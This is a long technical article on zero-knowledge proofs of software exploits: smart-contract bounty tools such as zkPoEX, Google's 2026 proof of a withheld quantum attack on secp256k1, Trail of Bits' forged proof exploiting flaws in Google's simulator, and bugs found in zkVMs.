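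"The bank holds less than the total of its recorded deposits" is a better predicate than "the bank's balance falls from 3 ether to 0", because Alice would cause the same fall by withdrawing her own money. After the attack, the bank holds nothing but its records still show Alice's 3 ether, whereas an honest withdrawal by Alice brings both figures to zero.

### zkPoEX, from a hackathon to real contracts

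The first of these systems to attract attention was zkPoEX, which won first place in the decentralised finance track at the 2023 ETHDenver hackathon. Two developers known as zkoranges and feder.eth built it on RISC Zero, a zkVM. Augot's *Zero-knowledge proofs of software vulnerabilities* uses a chess program to illustrate how RISC Zero separates public from secret data. The program reads a board and a secret move, checks that the move gives checkmate, and writes only the board to a public record called the journal. Anyone can then verify that the prover knows a checkmating move without learning what it is.

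zkPoEX replaces the rules of chess with a program that executes Ethereum transactions. Its test case was a re-entrancy attack. According to RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security*, the secret inputs were the attacking contract's code and the data sent to it, and the public input was the state of the accounts involved. The journal contained a hash of that state, the fall in the target's balance and a hash of the secret inputs.

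The program checked that the transaction succeeded and that the caller, the target and the attacking contract had different addresses. A customer using their own contract to withdraw a legitimate deposit could also pass these checks, so the verifier had to examine the starting state to know whether the drop in the balance was theft.

The proof took about 4 minutes and 16 GB of memory on an Apple M1 Max computer, after the developers reduced the number of repeated calls to save computation. A hobbyist could have generated such a proof in 2023, though the target was a toy example.

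A later version, online by February 2026, works with real contracts. The documentation for zkoranges' *zkPoEX* includes an example attack on a contract of the cryptocurrency exchange Sushi, starting from the state at an actual Ethereum block (a batch of transactions). The program first checks the path from the state root to every account and storage entry it uses. Without sending anything to the live network, it then places the secret attacking contract at an empty address, makes one call to it and tests a list of public assertions, such as "this address's balance goes from this amount to that one".

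A prover can give accounts extra money before the simulated attack begins, so a sceptical verifier should insist on the assertion `no-deals`, which shows that the prover did not. Another assertion, `not-owner`, is meant to rule out a run in which the contract's rightful owner moves the funds.

The verifier must separately check that the state root comes from the real Ethereum chain, because otherwise a prover could invent a state in which the contract is broken. The proof covers only one transaction, so it excludes attacks that have to wait between steps. It also depends on the zkVM being correct and on the software that executes the transactions behaving exactly as Ethereum does. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) reports eleven bugs in three of six zkVMs, including one in RISC Zero that earned a $50,000 bounty.

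### A predicate written as a contract

The tool proof-of-exploit uses a zkEVM, a proof circuit that encodes the rules of Ethereum's virtual machine. Rollups, services that process Ethereum transactions in bulk, use zkEVMs to prove that they updated their records correctly. A rollup publishes its transactions, but the same circuit can prove that a secret transaction is valid.

The predicate is a small contract, `Challenge`, with one stored value, `isSolved`, that starts as false. The prover must find a transaction that changes it to true. For the bank, `Challenge` could call the secret attacking contract and then set `isSolved` to true only if the bank holds less than its recorded deposits. The proof's public data include the state root and a hash of `Challenge`'s code, so a bounty manager can tell exactly what the prover achieved. Anyone who can write a smart contract can write a predicate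 this way.

This approach leaves less software to trust. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh point out that with a zkVM, the verifier must trust the program that imitates Ethereum and the compiler that translated it. A zkEVM that works directly on Ethereum's instructions removes the need to trust either, but it usually requires larger circuits. The proof-of-exploit tool needed more than 200 GB of memory, over twelve times as much as the original zkPoEX. Its published example is a re-entrancy attack on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, and the block number dates it to about the end of 2023.

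The two memory figures come from different attacks and machines, so they only roughly indicate the computing resources each approach needs. The documentation for the newer zkPoEX gives no proving time. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh decline to compare speeds because nobody has measured the main systems on a common workload.

### 0xHacked and the evidence on uptake

0xHacked, a Hong Kong group that later renamed itself SecurFi, tried to build a bounty platform where researchers would claim a reward by submitting a proof, without disclosing any details of the exploit. They could generate the proof online or on their own computers with SecurFi's *zkProver* (2023), which also runs on RISC Zero. The documentation advises against using it without a graphics processor because it "might be very slow". The code dates from May 2023, and its last recorded update was in June 2024.

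None of these projects reports that anyone has paid a bounty for such a proof. RISC Zero itself does not ask for one. The HackenProof page for one of its bounty programs, *RISC Zero Blockchain Verifiers*, requires a clear written description and steps to reproduce the problem. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh list exploit disclosure among the main applications of zkEVMs, but the available evidence shows only prototypes and demonstrations.

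A researcher can collect a large reward without a proof when the bounty is the money inside the contract. The security firm zkSecurity reports that a member of its team took a challenge bounty worth about $500,000, apparently by exploiting the flaw itself. The challenge had been open since June 27, 2025. Nobody has to judge whether an exploit works under this arrangement, but the sponsor has to put the whole sum at risk.

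### Paying for the exploit

A bounty without a referee would work roughly like this:

1. The researcher sends the contract's owner a proof. The statement includes the researcher's payment address and a hash of the exploit.
2. The owner checks the proof and locks the reward in an escrow contract.
3. The researcher gives the owner the exploit, which the owner checks against the hash.
4. The owner fixes or pauses the vulnerable contract.
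5. The escrow contract pays the researcher.

The escrow contract can also check the proof. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh estimate that checking a short proof on Ethereum uses 200,000 to 400,000 units of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. The example attack transaction for proof-of-exploit used about 98,000, so checking a proof would use two to four times as much gas as that attack, but this is not the main obstacle.

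The owner might find the bug after step 1 and never lock up the reward. The proof shows that a search is worthwhile, and the assertions show which balance is at risk. zkoranges warns that a determined verifier can sometimes figure out how an attack works. Once the owner has fixed the contract, the researcher can reveal the exploit and point to the earlier hash. That would embarrass the owner but not force them to pay.

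Owners can reduce this risk by depositing the reward before any proof arrives. The bounty company Immunefi introduced on-chain vaults for such deposits in September 2023, according to The Block's *Immunefi launches on-chain vaults in first milestone to decentralizing bug bounty platform* (2023). A funded vault shows that the money exists, but someone still has to decide who deserves it.

That decision often depends on severity. CryptoSlate describes a list of grievances that hackers compiled about bounty programs. By their account, a researcher found a flaw that exposed over $680 million on the Arbitrum network and received $780,000, although the advertised reward was $2 million. Another researcher reported a way to steal up to $14 million from users of dHEDGE, an investment platform, and got $500 because the problem was supposedly "well-known". A proof could have settled how much money each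 attack would take, but not whether the flaw was new to the owner or covered by the program's rules.

The owner could publish the predicate and a reward formula in advance, such as 10% of the loss. For the bank, that would be 0.3 ether. But a researcher could manipulate a simple formula by depositing 1,000 ether in the bank, proving that an attack would take 1,003, collecting a reward of 100.3 and withdrawing the deposit. The formula would need a cap, or would have to count only other people's money.

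Ethereum transactions are usually visible before they enter a block, and automated traders copy profitable ones and pay a higher fee to go first. This front-running causes two problems. If the escrow contract accepted any valid proof, a trader could copy it and claim the reward, so the statement should contain the researcher's address. The greater danger is at step 3. If the researcher sent the exploit to the escrow contract to check the hash, anybody could read the exploit and rob the bank before the owner reacted.

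Contingent payments avoid that danger because only a decryption key appears on the blockchain. They also combine steps 3 and 5, so the owner pays at the moment they learn the exploit. If payment is due only after the fix, the owner can delay both.

A proof can also go out of date, because it concerns one past state of the blockchain. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a proof that takes four minutes to generate is about 20 blocks out of date when it is finished. The bug will usually still be there, but the money may have gone, or someone may have paused the contract. The owner could ask for a new proof based on a recent block before locking up the reward.

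None of these steps prevents the researcher from using the exploit or selling it to somebody else. The researcher might also send the proof with a demand for far more than the advertised bounty. The proof makes this threat more credible than an ordinary one, which the owner could doubt. The zkPoEX license terms forbid extortion, but they are unlikely to deter anyone willing to steal. The threat is also more serious than for most software, because the attacker can take the money directly without finding a buyer for the exploit.

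*ProofOfHack*, a project from an ETHGlobal hackathon in Paris, is an alternative that doesn't use zero knowledge. The owner defines in advance what counts as a hack. A researcher submits the exploit to the blockchain, where the contract runs it, reverses its effects, and then pauses itself or pays a reward. A single transaction therefore handles severity, payment and the emergency response. However, the exploit is visible while that transaction waits to enter a block, so a thief could copy it and use it for real. The developers think front-running could also help, because a trader who spots a thief's transaction could use it to pause the contract first.

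### Release on a timer

Another hackathon-style prototype, tripster-hackers' *zkTripster*, is meant for cases where the owner would rather pay for silence than fix a flaw. The researcher proves that the exploit works and encrypts it so that anyone can read it after a set date. A second proof can show that the encrypted file contains the exploit. The owner can pay to see it earlier, but paying doesn't prevent its publication.

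One way to build such a timer is with drand, a network of organisations that jointly publish a random value at regular intervals. The value for a future date serves as the decryption key, which nobody has before then unless enough of the organisations collude. *Orchid Mantis* (unprovable, 2026) combines this timer with proofs from another zkVM, SP1, and with a public log that records when the researcher made the proof. The software is an experimental first version.

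A timer protects users from an owner who would rather ignore the problem. But it also prevents the researcher from waiting longer, so if the contract can't be fixed by the deadline, every thief gets a working exploit. An owner may also see an offer of early access as little different from a threat, since refusing to pay leaves less time to prepare a fix. The approach seems reasonable if the owner can pause the contract within minutes, but reckless if nobody can change it.

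### Proving that a planted bug exists

A sponsor can also be the prover. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that sponsors hide a bug in the software and offer a prize for finding it. Researchers may not bother to search if there might be no real bugs. A planted bug guarantees that there is a prize to win, and researchers may find real bugs while looking for it.

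In one of the paper's examples, a sponsor invites two researchers and has a prize budget of 0.5 units. There is an even chance that a real bug exists, each researcher who searches has an even chance of finding it, and finding it is worth 2 units to the sponsor. Each researcher's cost of searching is between 0 and 1. Planting a bug raises the sponsor's expected gain from at most 0.088 to 0.111, because it makes searching worthwhile for more researchers. By the paper's formula, the chance of finding the real bug, if there is one, rises from about 12% to 21%. These numbers come from a theoretical model, and the paper does not test the idea on a real program.

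Researchers need some assurance that the planted bug exists, since a dishonest sponsor could advertise one and never insert it. The sponsor could publish a hash commitment and open it when the competition ends, but by then the researchers have done the work. A zero-knowledge proof would convince them at the start without revealing where the bug is. Unlike someone reporting a real flaw, the sponsor can choose a bug that the available proof tools handle easily.

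Planted bugs could also help sponsors deal with bad reports. Gersbach and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 25% of submissions to major bounty platforms are valid, and suggest giving priority to researchers who have also found the planted bug. A proof of exploit would filter reports more directly, if the predicate was sound. For smart contracts, the sponsor would have to plant the bug in a test copy, because a thief could use a bug planted in the live contract to steal customers' money.

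## Google's proof of a withheld quantum attack, March 2026

On March 30, 2026, nine researchers from Google, UC Berkeley, Stanford University and the Ethereum Foundation, including the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, submitted *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026). The paper reported that a future quantum computer could break the keys that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum with far fewer resources than earlier designs needed. The researchers published the resources required for the attack and a zero-knowledge proof of its most resource-intensive step, but they kept the quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would run, secret.

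The SIEVE teams' proofs concerned flaws that were already public or came from a game, and the smart-contract proofs were demonstrations. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* describes the Google proof as the first use of zero knowledge to disclose a new vulnerability responsibly. Succinct makes SP1, the zkVM Google used, so it has an interest in making that claim. But Aaronson also writes in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way.

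Peter Shor published the algorithm behind the attack in 1994, and experts agree that it would break these keys on a large enough quantum computer. Google withheld its method for running the algorithm with few computing resources, so the proof had to show both that the method gives a correct result and what resources it needs.

### The cost of breaking a key

Point addition combines two points on an elliptic curve into a third. A private key is a secret number k, and the matching public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point G on the curve to itself k times. The best known methods for ordinary computers need about 2¹²⁸ point operations to recover k from the public key, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open competition to improve quantum circuits for point addition.

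Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, measure the attack in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit and can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A logical qubit combines hundreds of physical qubits so that the machine can correct errors. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and the number of these gates largely determines the attack's running time.

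Google announced two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. According to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), the best earlier design, by Litinski, needed around 200 million gates and about twice as many qubits. A design by Chevignard and colleagues needed only about 1,100 qubits, but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher openly published circuits with qubit and gate counts similar to Google's.

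### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's quantum researchers had previously published their attack designs in full, including circuits for breaking RSA, another common form of encryption. Gidney (2026), a co-author of the paper, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* why they withheld the circuits this time. Gidney had found a more efficient method of point addition about a year earlier and intended to publish it, but met objections that a quantum computer able to use it might exist within years, and that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption in time. Gidney considers such a computer possible but unlikely on that timescale. The group compromised on a proof, which would give defenders the resource estimates they needed for planning without giving attackers the circuits. Gidney has since come to favour open publication.

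Babbush and colleagues compare their decision to withhold the circuits to coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher keeps a flaw secret while the vendor fixes it. These embargoes usually last a few months, but researchers often extend them for flaws in hardware or technical standards. Moving a decentralised currency to new cryptography is also slow, because no vendor can issue a patch for everyone. The comparison is weaker on publication, because an ordinary embargo ends with it and Babbush and Neven set no date for releasing the circuits.

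Also keeping the attack's resource requirements secret would have been risky, because people who overestimate them may put off replacing their cryptography until it is too late. Google therefore wanted to publish the figures, after consulting the US government.

Babbush and Neven argue that publishing an unsubstantiated estimate of the resources needed for a quantum attack can itself be an attack on a cryptocurrency. A coin's value depends partly on public confidence, so a false report of an attack needing few resources could do damage even without a quantum computer. Babbush and colleagues also expected cryptocurrency users to be sceptical of a claim with no supporting data. A proof addresses both concerns because it gives outsiders a reason to believe a true estimate, which they would not have for a false one.

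### What the two proofs state

The statement for the version with fewer qubits is, in substance:

> I know a quantum circuit with this published hash that uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2,700,000 Toffoli gates and 17,000,000 operations in total, and correctly computes point addition on the curve secp256k1 for all 9,024 test inputs derived from that hash.

The second statement is the same except that the limits are 1,425 qubits and 2,100,000 Toffoli gates. The Toffoli figure includes the closely related CCZ gate and is an average over the tests, because the circuit skips some gates depending on measurement results during the run. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use secp256k1.

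In Google's proof, the witness is a secret circuit, which is a program for a quantum computer. The public program is a simulator that runs the circuit, checks its answers and counts its operations. In the earlier proofs of exploit, the public program was the target, and the witness was an input that made it misbehave.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. This circuit adds 1 to a number from 0 to 7, stored in three qubits, with 7 wrapping round to 0:

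1. If the last two qubits are both 1, flip the first. This is a Toffoli gate.
2. If the last qubit is 1, flip the middle one.
3. Flip the last qubit.

If the qubits start at 011 (3 in binary), they change to 111, then 101, then 100 (4). The corresponding statement would be "I know a circuit with at most three qubits, one Toffoli gate and three operations that correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 7". Google made the same kind of claim about a circuit several million times as long, but used random tests because nobody could try every pair of points.

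### Testing a quantum circuit on an ordinary computer

Google's proofs cover only the attack's point-addition step. This step can be simulated because it is ordinary arithmetic, in which a definite pair of points produces a definite point. The full attack depends on a vast superposition, and simulating an arbitrary circuit of 1,175 qubits is infeasible because the simulator might have to track 2¹¹⁷⁵ combinations of zeros and ones.

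For points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) with different x values, the sum (x₃, y₃) is

> s = (y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂), x₃ = s² − x₁ − x₂, y₃ = s(x₁ − x₃) − y₁,

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. A toy version of secp256k1 uses the same equation, y² = x³ + 7, modulo 17. To add (5, 9) and (2, 10), the circuit must first divide −1 by 3. The answer is 11, because 3 × 11 = 33, which is −1 modulo 17. Then x₃ is 121 − 7 = 114, or 12 modulo 17, and y₃ is 11 × (5 − 12) − 9 = −86, or 16. A circuit passes this test if it returns (12, 16). Long and colleagues identify the division as the most expensive part of a quantum point addition.

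Google's circuits belong to a restricted class that Babbush and colleagues call "kickmix" circuits. These contain reversible logic gates, operations that change only the sign or phase of part of a superposition, and a particular kind of measurement. When a kickmix circuit starts with each qubit set to a definite zero or one, its state never includes more than a few combinations of zeros and ones, so an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit.

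The circuit uses measurements to clear its scratch qubits. Shor's algorithm relies on interference between parts of a superposition, and intermediate values left in these qubits would spoil it. A circuit can clear them by running part of the calculation backwards, but this roughly doubles the number of gates. Measuring a scratch qubit takes fewer gates, but half the time it flips the sign of part of the superposition, which the circuit then has to correct. The simulator uses pseudo-random numbers in place of the random measurement results.

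### Drawing the tests from a hash of the secret

Google used the Fiat-Shamir method to choose the 9,024 tests, because if it had chosen them itself, it could have built a circuit that worked only on those inputs. The program feeds the whole secret circuit into SHAKE256, a hash function that can produce as much output as needed, and uses the output to choose random multiples of G as the points to add. Because the tests depend on the whole circuit, changing a single operation in it changes all of them.

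Suppose a circuit gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs. The chance that it passes every test is

> 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

The proof needs thousands of tests to prevent grinding, in which a dishonest prover keeps altering a faulty circuit until it happens to pass. Adding a pair of operations that cancel out gives the circuit a new hash, and therefore new tests, without changing what it computes. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass 100 tests 37% of the time, so the prover would need about three attempts on average. With 9,024 tests, the prover would need about 2¹³⁰ attempts, which no computer could complete. A circuit with a higher error rate would need even more.

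Protecting against grinding requires more tests. If a verifier chose the tests after the prover had committed to a circuit, the prover would get only one attempt, and 1,375 tests would reduce the chance of missing a 1% error rate to one in a million. Google's public proof needed more than six times as many.

The tests show that a circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, assuming the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers. But a circuit wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, so a determined prover could get it accepted. A circuit that passed on the first attempt probably has an error rate well below 1%, but the proof does not show how many circuits the prover tried.

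Errors on a small share of inputs hardly matter for the attack. Babbush and colleagues explain that if 1% of the points in a superposition are wrong, those errors make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time. By that rule, 28 additions in a row, each wrong on 1% of inputs, would cause at most 28% of runs to fail, and an attacker could run the algorithm again after a failure.

### Running the simulator inside SP1

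Google wrote the simulator as an ordinary program in the language Rust and compiled it for SP1. The secret circuit is its private input, and the program does four things:

1. It computes a second hash of the circuit, using SHA-256, and publishes it with the claimed limits on qubits and gates.
2. It derives the 9,024 tests from the circuit.
3. It simulates the circuit on each test and stops with an error if an answer is wrong.
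4. It checks that the circuit stays within the claimed limits.

If the program is correct, a proof that it finished without an error therefore proves the whole statement. The SHA-256 hash is also a commitment to the circuit.

The execution trace of this program is several billion rows long. Proving it in one piece would be impractical, so SP1 cuts it into shards of roughly 2²² (about four million) instructions. A run of 10 billion instructions would produce about 2,400 shards. SP1 proves each shard separately with a type of proof called a STARK. It then produces further proofs that the earlier ones are valid, until a single STARK covers the entire run.

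SP1's STARKs are quick to check but not zero knowledge, so publishing one might reveal something about the circuit. SP1 therefore uses a different system, Groth16, in the last step to prove that it has a valid STARK. The Groth16 proof is zero knowledge and only a few hundred bytes long. Google published this proof and kept the others private.

Neither Babbush and Neven nor Trail of Bits gives the time, hardware or money that the proofs required, but the amount of computation can be roughly estimated. Simulating 17 million operations on 9,024 inputs, one input at a time, would take about 153 billion steps. A 64-bit processor can work on 64 inputs at once by giving each its own bit in a word, which reduces the total to about 2.4 billion. That is consistent with the run of several billion cycles that Babbush and colleagues describe. The Google run was more than a thousand times as long as the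 longest run that Galois proved, the 1.3-million-step Heartbleed attack on OpenSSL, although the two processors differ and the Galois circuit also had to detect a data leak.

Succinct claims that a disclosure like this was impractical even two years earlier because each proof needed months of custom engineering. The zkPoEX project had already avoided that work in 2023 by using a zkVM, though only for a toy attack. The larger change by 2026 was probably that zkVMs could handle longer computations.

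The verifier still has to trust the simulator. Trail of Bits found flaws in it and forged a proof of even lower resource requirements, which led Google to publish a corrected version on April 15.

Quantum computers also threaten the proof system, Groth16, which relies on elliptic curves and a trusted setup. The setup creates a secret that its participants must destroy. Babbush and colleagues warn that a quantum computer could recover this secret, after which an ordinary computer could carry out further attacks. A machine capable of breaking Bitcoin keys could therefore also help forge a proof that someone knows how to break them. A Groth16 proof made after such a machine exists would be poor evidence, but this does not weaken a proof from 2026, when none existed.

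### From one addition to the full attack

The proofs establish the quantum computing resources needed for one point addition. The resources needed for the full attack follow from published reasoning, which experts can check without seeing the secret circuits.

Shor's algorithm calculates uG + vQ, where Q is the public key, for every pair of 256-bit numbers u and v at once. Taking one bit of u or v at a time would require 512 point additions. The attack instead takes 16 bits at a time, a group known as a window. Each window selects one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 points from a table that an ordinary computer has prepared, so 32 additions are enough. The first only needs to copy a point from its table, and extra work on an ordinary computer afterwards can replace the last three. The number of additions left is

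> 2 × 256/16 − 4 = 28.

Each addition looks up values from its table three times, and each lookup takes about 65,536 Toffoli gates. The windows are not larger because, with 32-bit windows, the lookups for a single addition would take about 13 billion gates. The window also needs 16 qubits, which the computer reuses from one addition to the next.

| | Fewer qubits | Fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates in one addition (proved) | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 |
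| Toffoli gates including lookups | 2,896,608 | 2,296,608 |
| Toffoli gates in 28 additions | 81.1 million | 64.3 million |
| Google's announced limit | 90 million | 70 million |
| Qubits for one addition (proved) | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Qubits for the full attack | 1,191 | 1,441 |
| Google's announced limit | 1,200 | 1,450 |

The announced limits leave some room for smaller resource requirements that this calculation omits. Schrottenloher uses the same formula for the independent circuits, and Babbush and colleagues note that work on this attack has used the formula's main components since 2019. This step is therefore well supported, even though the zero-knowledge proofs do not cover it.

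The estimates of physical qubits and running time are less certain because they describe a machine that nobody has built. Google estimates fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, or roughly 350 for each logical qubit in the larger version. It assumes superconducting hardware in which each qubit connects to four neighbours and about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Babbush and Neven call the total an approximately 20-fold reduction. Better circuits account for only part of that, since Schrottenloher puts the savings in qubits and gates at a factor of two to three each. Google also assumed that logical qubits could be stored more densely, and the earlier estimate it cites, about 9 million physical qubits, was for a machine that computes with light.

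For the running time, Babbush and colleagues assume that the control system needs 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, and add 50% for each Toffoli gate. The version with fewer gates then takes

> 70,000,000 × 15 microseconds = 1,050 seconds,

or about 18 minutes. The first half of the algorithm depends only on G, which is the same for every Bitcoin user. An attacker could complete that half in advance and wait, so the time from seeing a public key to finding the private key would be about nine minutes.

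Nine minutes matters because many Bitcoin users reveal their public key only when they send a payment, which then takes about ten minutes on average to enter a block. A thief who found the private key in that time could send the money elsewhere first. If the control system took 100 microseconds to react, the attack would take about an hour and a half by the same calculation, and most payments would be safe from this kind of theft. Babbush and colleagues do not expect the first machines based on trapped ions or neutral atoms to be fast enough, since their basic operations are hundreds of times slower.

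News coverage has sometimes confused these figures. Bischoff gives 1,175 logical qubits and more than two million Toffoli gates as the requirements for breaking the encryption, but those are limits for one of 28 additions. Bischoff also applies the 20-fold reduction to logical qubits instead of physical ones. In July 2026 the record was just under 100 logical qubits, so no existing machine could run even one addition.

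## How a false proof was made to pass, April 2026

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits published a false proof that he had a quantum circuit for point addition with fewer operations and qubits than either of Google's circuits, and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof. Ryan had no such circuit, but had found two flaws in Google's checking program.

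| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Forged claim | What Ryan really had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 | 8,288,880 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 | 5,980,691 |

Ryan's circuit actually had more than twice as many Toffoli gates as either of Google's circuits. It also contained steps that no quantum computer can perform.

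Ryan carried out the attack using only the private input, a file describing the secret circuit, and left the checking program unchanged. The forged proof has the same verification key as Google's original proofs, and this key identifies the exact compiled program that the prover ran. Ryan needed a file that would make the simulator report the wrong resource counts, which is the same task as finding an exploit for any other program.

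### An operation that ran without being counted

The circuit file is a list of operations. Each has a code number for its type, followed by the numbers of the qubits and ordinary bits it uses. There are 18 types, including the Toffoli gate. For each operation, the simulator looks up the code number in one table to find which counter to increase, and in another to find the instructions that carry out the operation.

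Suppose the first table fills lines 1 to 18 of a page and the second fills lines 19 to 36. If a Toffoli gate has code 5, line 5 leads to "add one to the Toffoli count" and line 23 leads to "perform a Toffoli gate". An honest file contains the code 5, so the processor visits both lines. A malicious file contains 23, so the processor goes straight to line 23, performs the gate and never adds it to the count.

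The real attack worked in much the same way, with different numbers. It succeeded because the program never checked whether a code number was one of the 18 valid ones. Rust, the language Google used, normally makes such checks hard to omit, but programmers can turn some of them off by marking code as "unsafe". Ryan assumes Google did so to save computation, since every check adds instructions that the zkVM has to prove. The call to `gets` in the ten-line lock program has the same kind of flaw.

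Ryan worked out the necessary code numbers from the compiled program and tried them on a small circuit that adds 64-bit numbers. The simulator accepted the circuit and reported no Toffoli gates.

Ryan also investigated a special qubit number that could bypass the qubit count and make the program write outside its memory for qubits. That might have worked on SP1's 32-bit processor, but Google had used the 64-bit version.

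### A gate that erased its own input

Leaving Toffoli gates uncounted was not enough to beat Google's figures, because the simulator still counted qubits and total operations. Ryan found it hard to build a quantum circuit with few qubits and few operations, because the work of clearing scratch qubits multiplies each time one part of the calculation calls another.

The second flaw removed this difficulty. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, but the simulator did not check that the three qubits were different. If all three are the same qubit, the gate flips a 1 to 0 and leaves a 0 unchanged, so the qubit always ends at 0 and its original value is erased.

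Quantum gates cannot erase a value because they have to be reversible, so the state after a gate always determines the state before it. A normal Toffoli gate is reversible because applying it twice restores the original values. With an erasing gate, Ryan could clear a scratch qubit in one operation and build the logic gates of an ordinary computer. The remaining task was to design an efficient conventional circuit for point addition.

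Ryan's first complete version used about 8 million operations and 1,288 qubits. It beat one of Google's proofs but was 113 qubits over the limit in the other. Division took up the most space. The usual method is an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, in which two numbers shrink as two others grow. In 2003 John Proos and Christof Zalka showed how the growing numbers can use the space that the shrinking ones free up. Ryan combined this idea with a faster variant of the algorithm, which reduced the space needed for division to 2.55 numbers of 256 bits each, below the 2.59 limit for beating Google.

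Generating the forged proof took about four hours on a machine with four Nvidia H100 graphics processors, according to *quantum zk proof poc*, the code that Trail of Bits released. Ryan notes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of operations. Each of Google's circuits, with about twice as many operations, would therefore take about eight hours on the same machine.

### Why nobody could see the trick

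The forged proof correctly established that Google's program had run on some private input, found the right answer in all 9,024 tests and finished without an error. The cryptography worked as intended, but the program was wrong because it could finish without an error even when the statement about a quantum circuit was false.

Both tricks would have been easy to spot in a published circuit, which would have contained operation codes that do not exist and gates with the same qubit listed three times, but the zero-knowledge property hid them. An expert would have doubted the claim of zero Toffoli gates, since the other gates cannot multiply two unknown numbers. But Ryan could have claimed any number, such as two million, and verifiers could not then have told the forgery from a real advance.

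Google corrected the program and made new proofs with the same limits on qubits and gates. The corrected program has a new verification key, so anyone who checks proofs against that key will reject the forgery, though the old software still accepts it. The hashes of Google's circuits also changed. Babbush and colleagues say this is because they now hash the circuit files directly, and that the circuits themselves are the same. Outsiders cannot confirm that the circuits are unchanged without the files, but the new proofs do not depend on it.

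Gidney confirmed that the flaws had allowed the software to accept invalid circuits. Trail of Bits said the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims. The new proofs support this conclusion, although the corrected simulator could contain other undiscovered flaws. Schrottenloher's circuits are stronger evidence because experts can inspect them.

### What a verifier has to trust

Ryan concludes that zero-knowledge proofs do not eliminate trust. They move it from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. Someone who accepts a proof that the toy lock opens is relying on five layers:

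1. **The predicate.** "The program calls `unlock_door`" has to describe the harm that matters.
2. **The checking program.** It has to run the lock's software faithfully and evaluate the predicate correctly.
3. **The compiler.** It has to translate the checking program into processor instructions or a proof circuit without changing what the program does.
4. **The proof system.** Its equations have to rule out every false run, and the software that checks them must not skip a step.
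5. **The cryptographic assumptions.** For example, the hash function has to behave like a source of random numbers, and nobody may have kept the secret from a trusted setup.

A flaw in a single layer can be enough to forge a proof. Ryan's attack used a flaw in the second layer, and researchers have also found serious flaws in the layers below it.

### Bugs in compilers and zkVMs

Some compilers translate programs directly into proof circuits. Dongwei Xiao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested four that companies use, as Handelman reports in *NDSS 2025*. They rewrote programs in ways that should not affect the result, compiled both versions and looked for differences. They found 21 bugs, 15 of which the developers soon fixed. They also showed how an attacker might exploit some of the bugs. A compiler bug can be hard to notice because the source code a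 verifier reads may be correct.

In 2025, two bugs in version 3.4.0 of SP1, the zkVM that Google used, let a prover forge the output of any program, according to LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM*. SP1 tied a program's public output to the proof only at the end of the run. If the run stopped early, the prover could insert any output. The check that should have rejected unfinished runs was missing from the first stage at which SP1 combines the proofs of separate shards.

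The forger stopped the program just as its main part began, wrote in the desired output, discarded the remaining shard and marked the run as complete. The researchers used this method to "prove" that 42 is a prime number, and that they held the private key for the address that received Bitcoin's first mining reward. This attack, unlike Ryan's, did not depend on a mistake in the checking program. But SP1's later stages contained the missing check, so the forger could not have compressed the proof into the short Groth16 form that Google published.

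Hochrainer and colleagues found a flaw in RISC Zero's equations that let a dishonest prover show that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. The division instruction reads two numbers from two registers, but because an equation was missing, the prover could use the first number twice, and 7 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 0. The flaw affected every instruction that used three registers, so a prover could use false results to steer a program to an outcome that no real input produces. RISC Zero had already undergone security audits. The repair changed 43 files.

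Some bugs have the opposite effect and stop an honest prover from proving a true statement. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes tests in 2026 that ran the same programs on several zkVMs and on a trusted simulator of the processor. The tests revealed seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, none of which would have let a prover cheat. One stopped SP1 from proving a valid program that added 7 and 3 and then discarded the result. Such a bug could prevent a researcher with a working exploit from proving it. To confirm that their tool could detect forgeries, the testers also reproduced a known RISC Zero bug that let a prover invent the values a program read from memory.

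### Attacks on the Fiat-Shamir method

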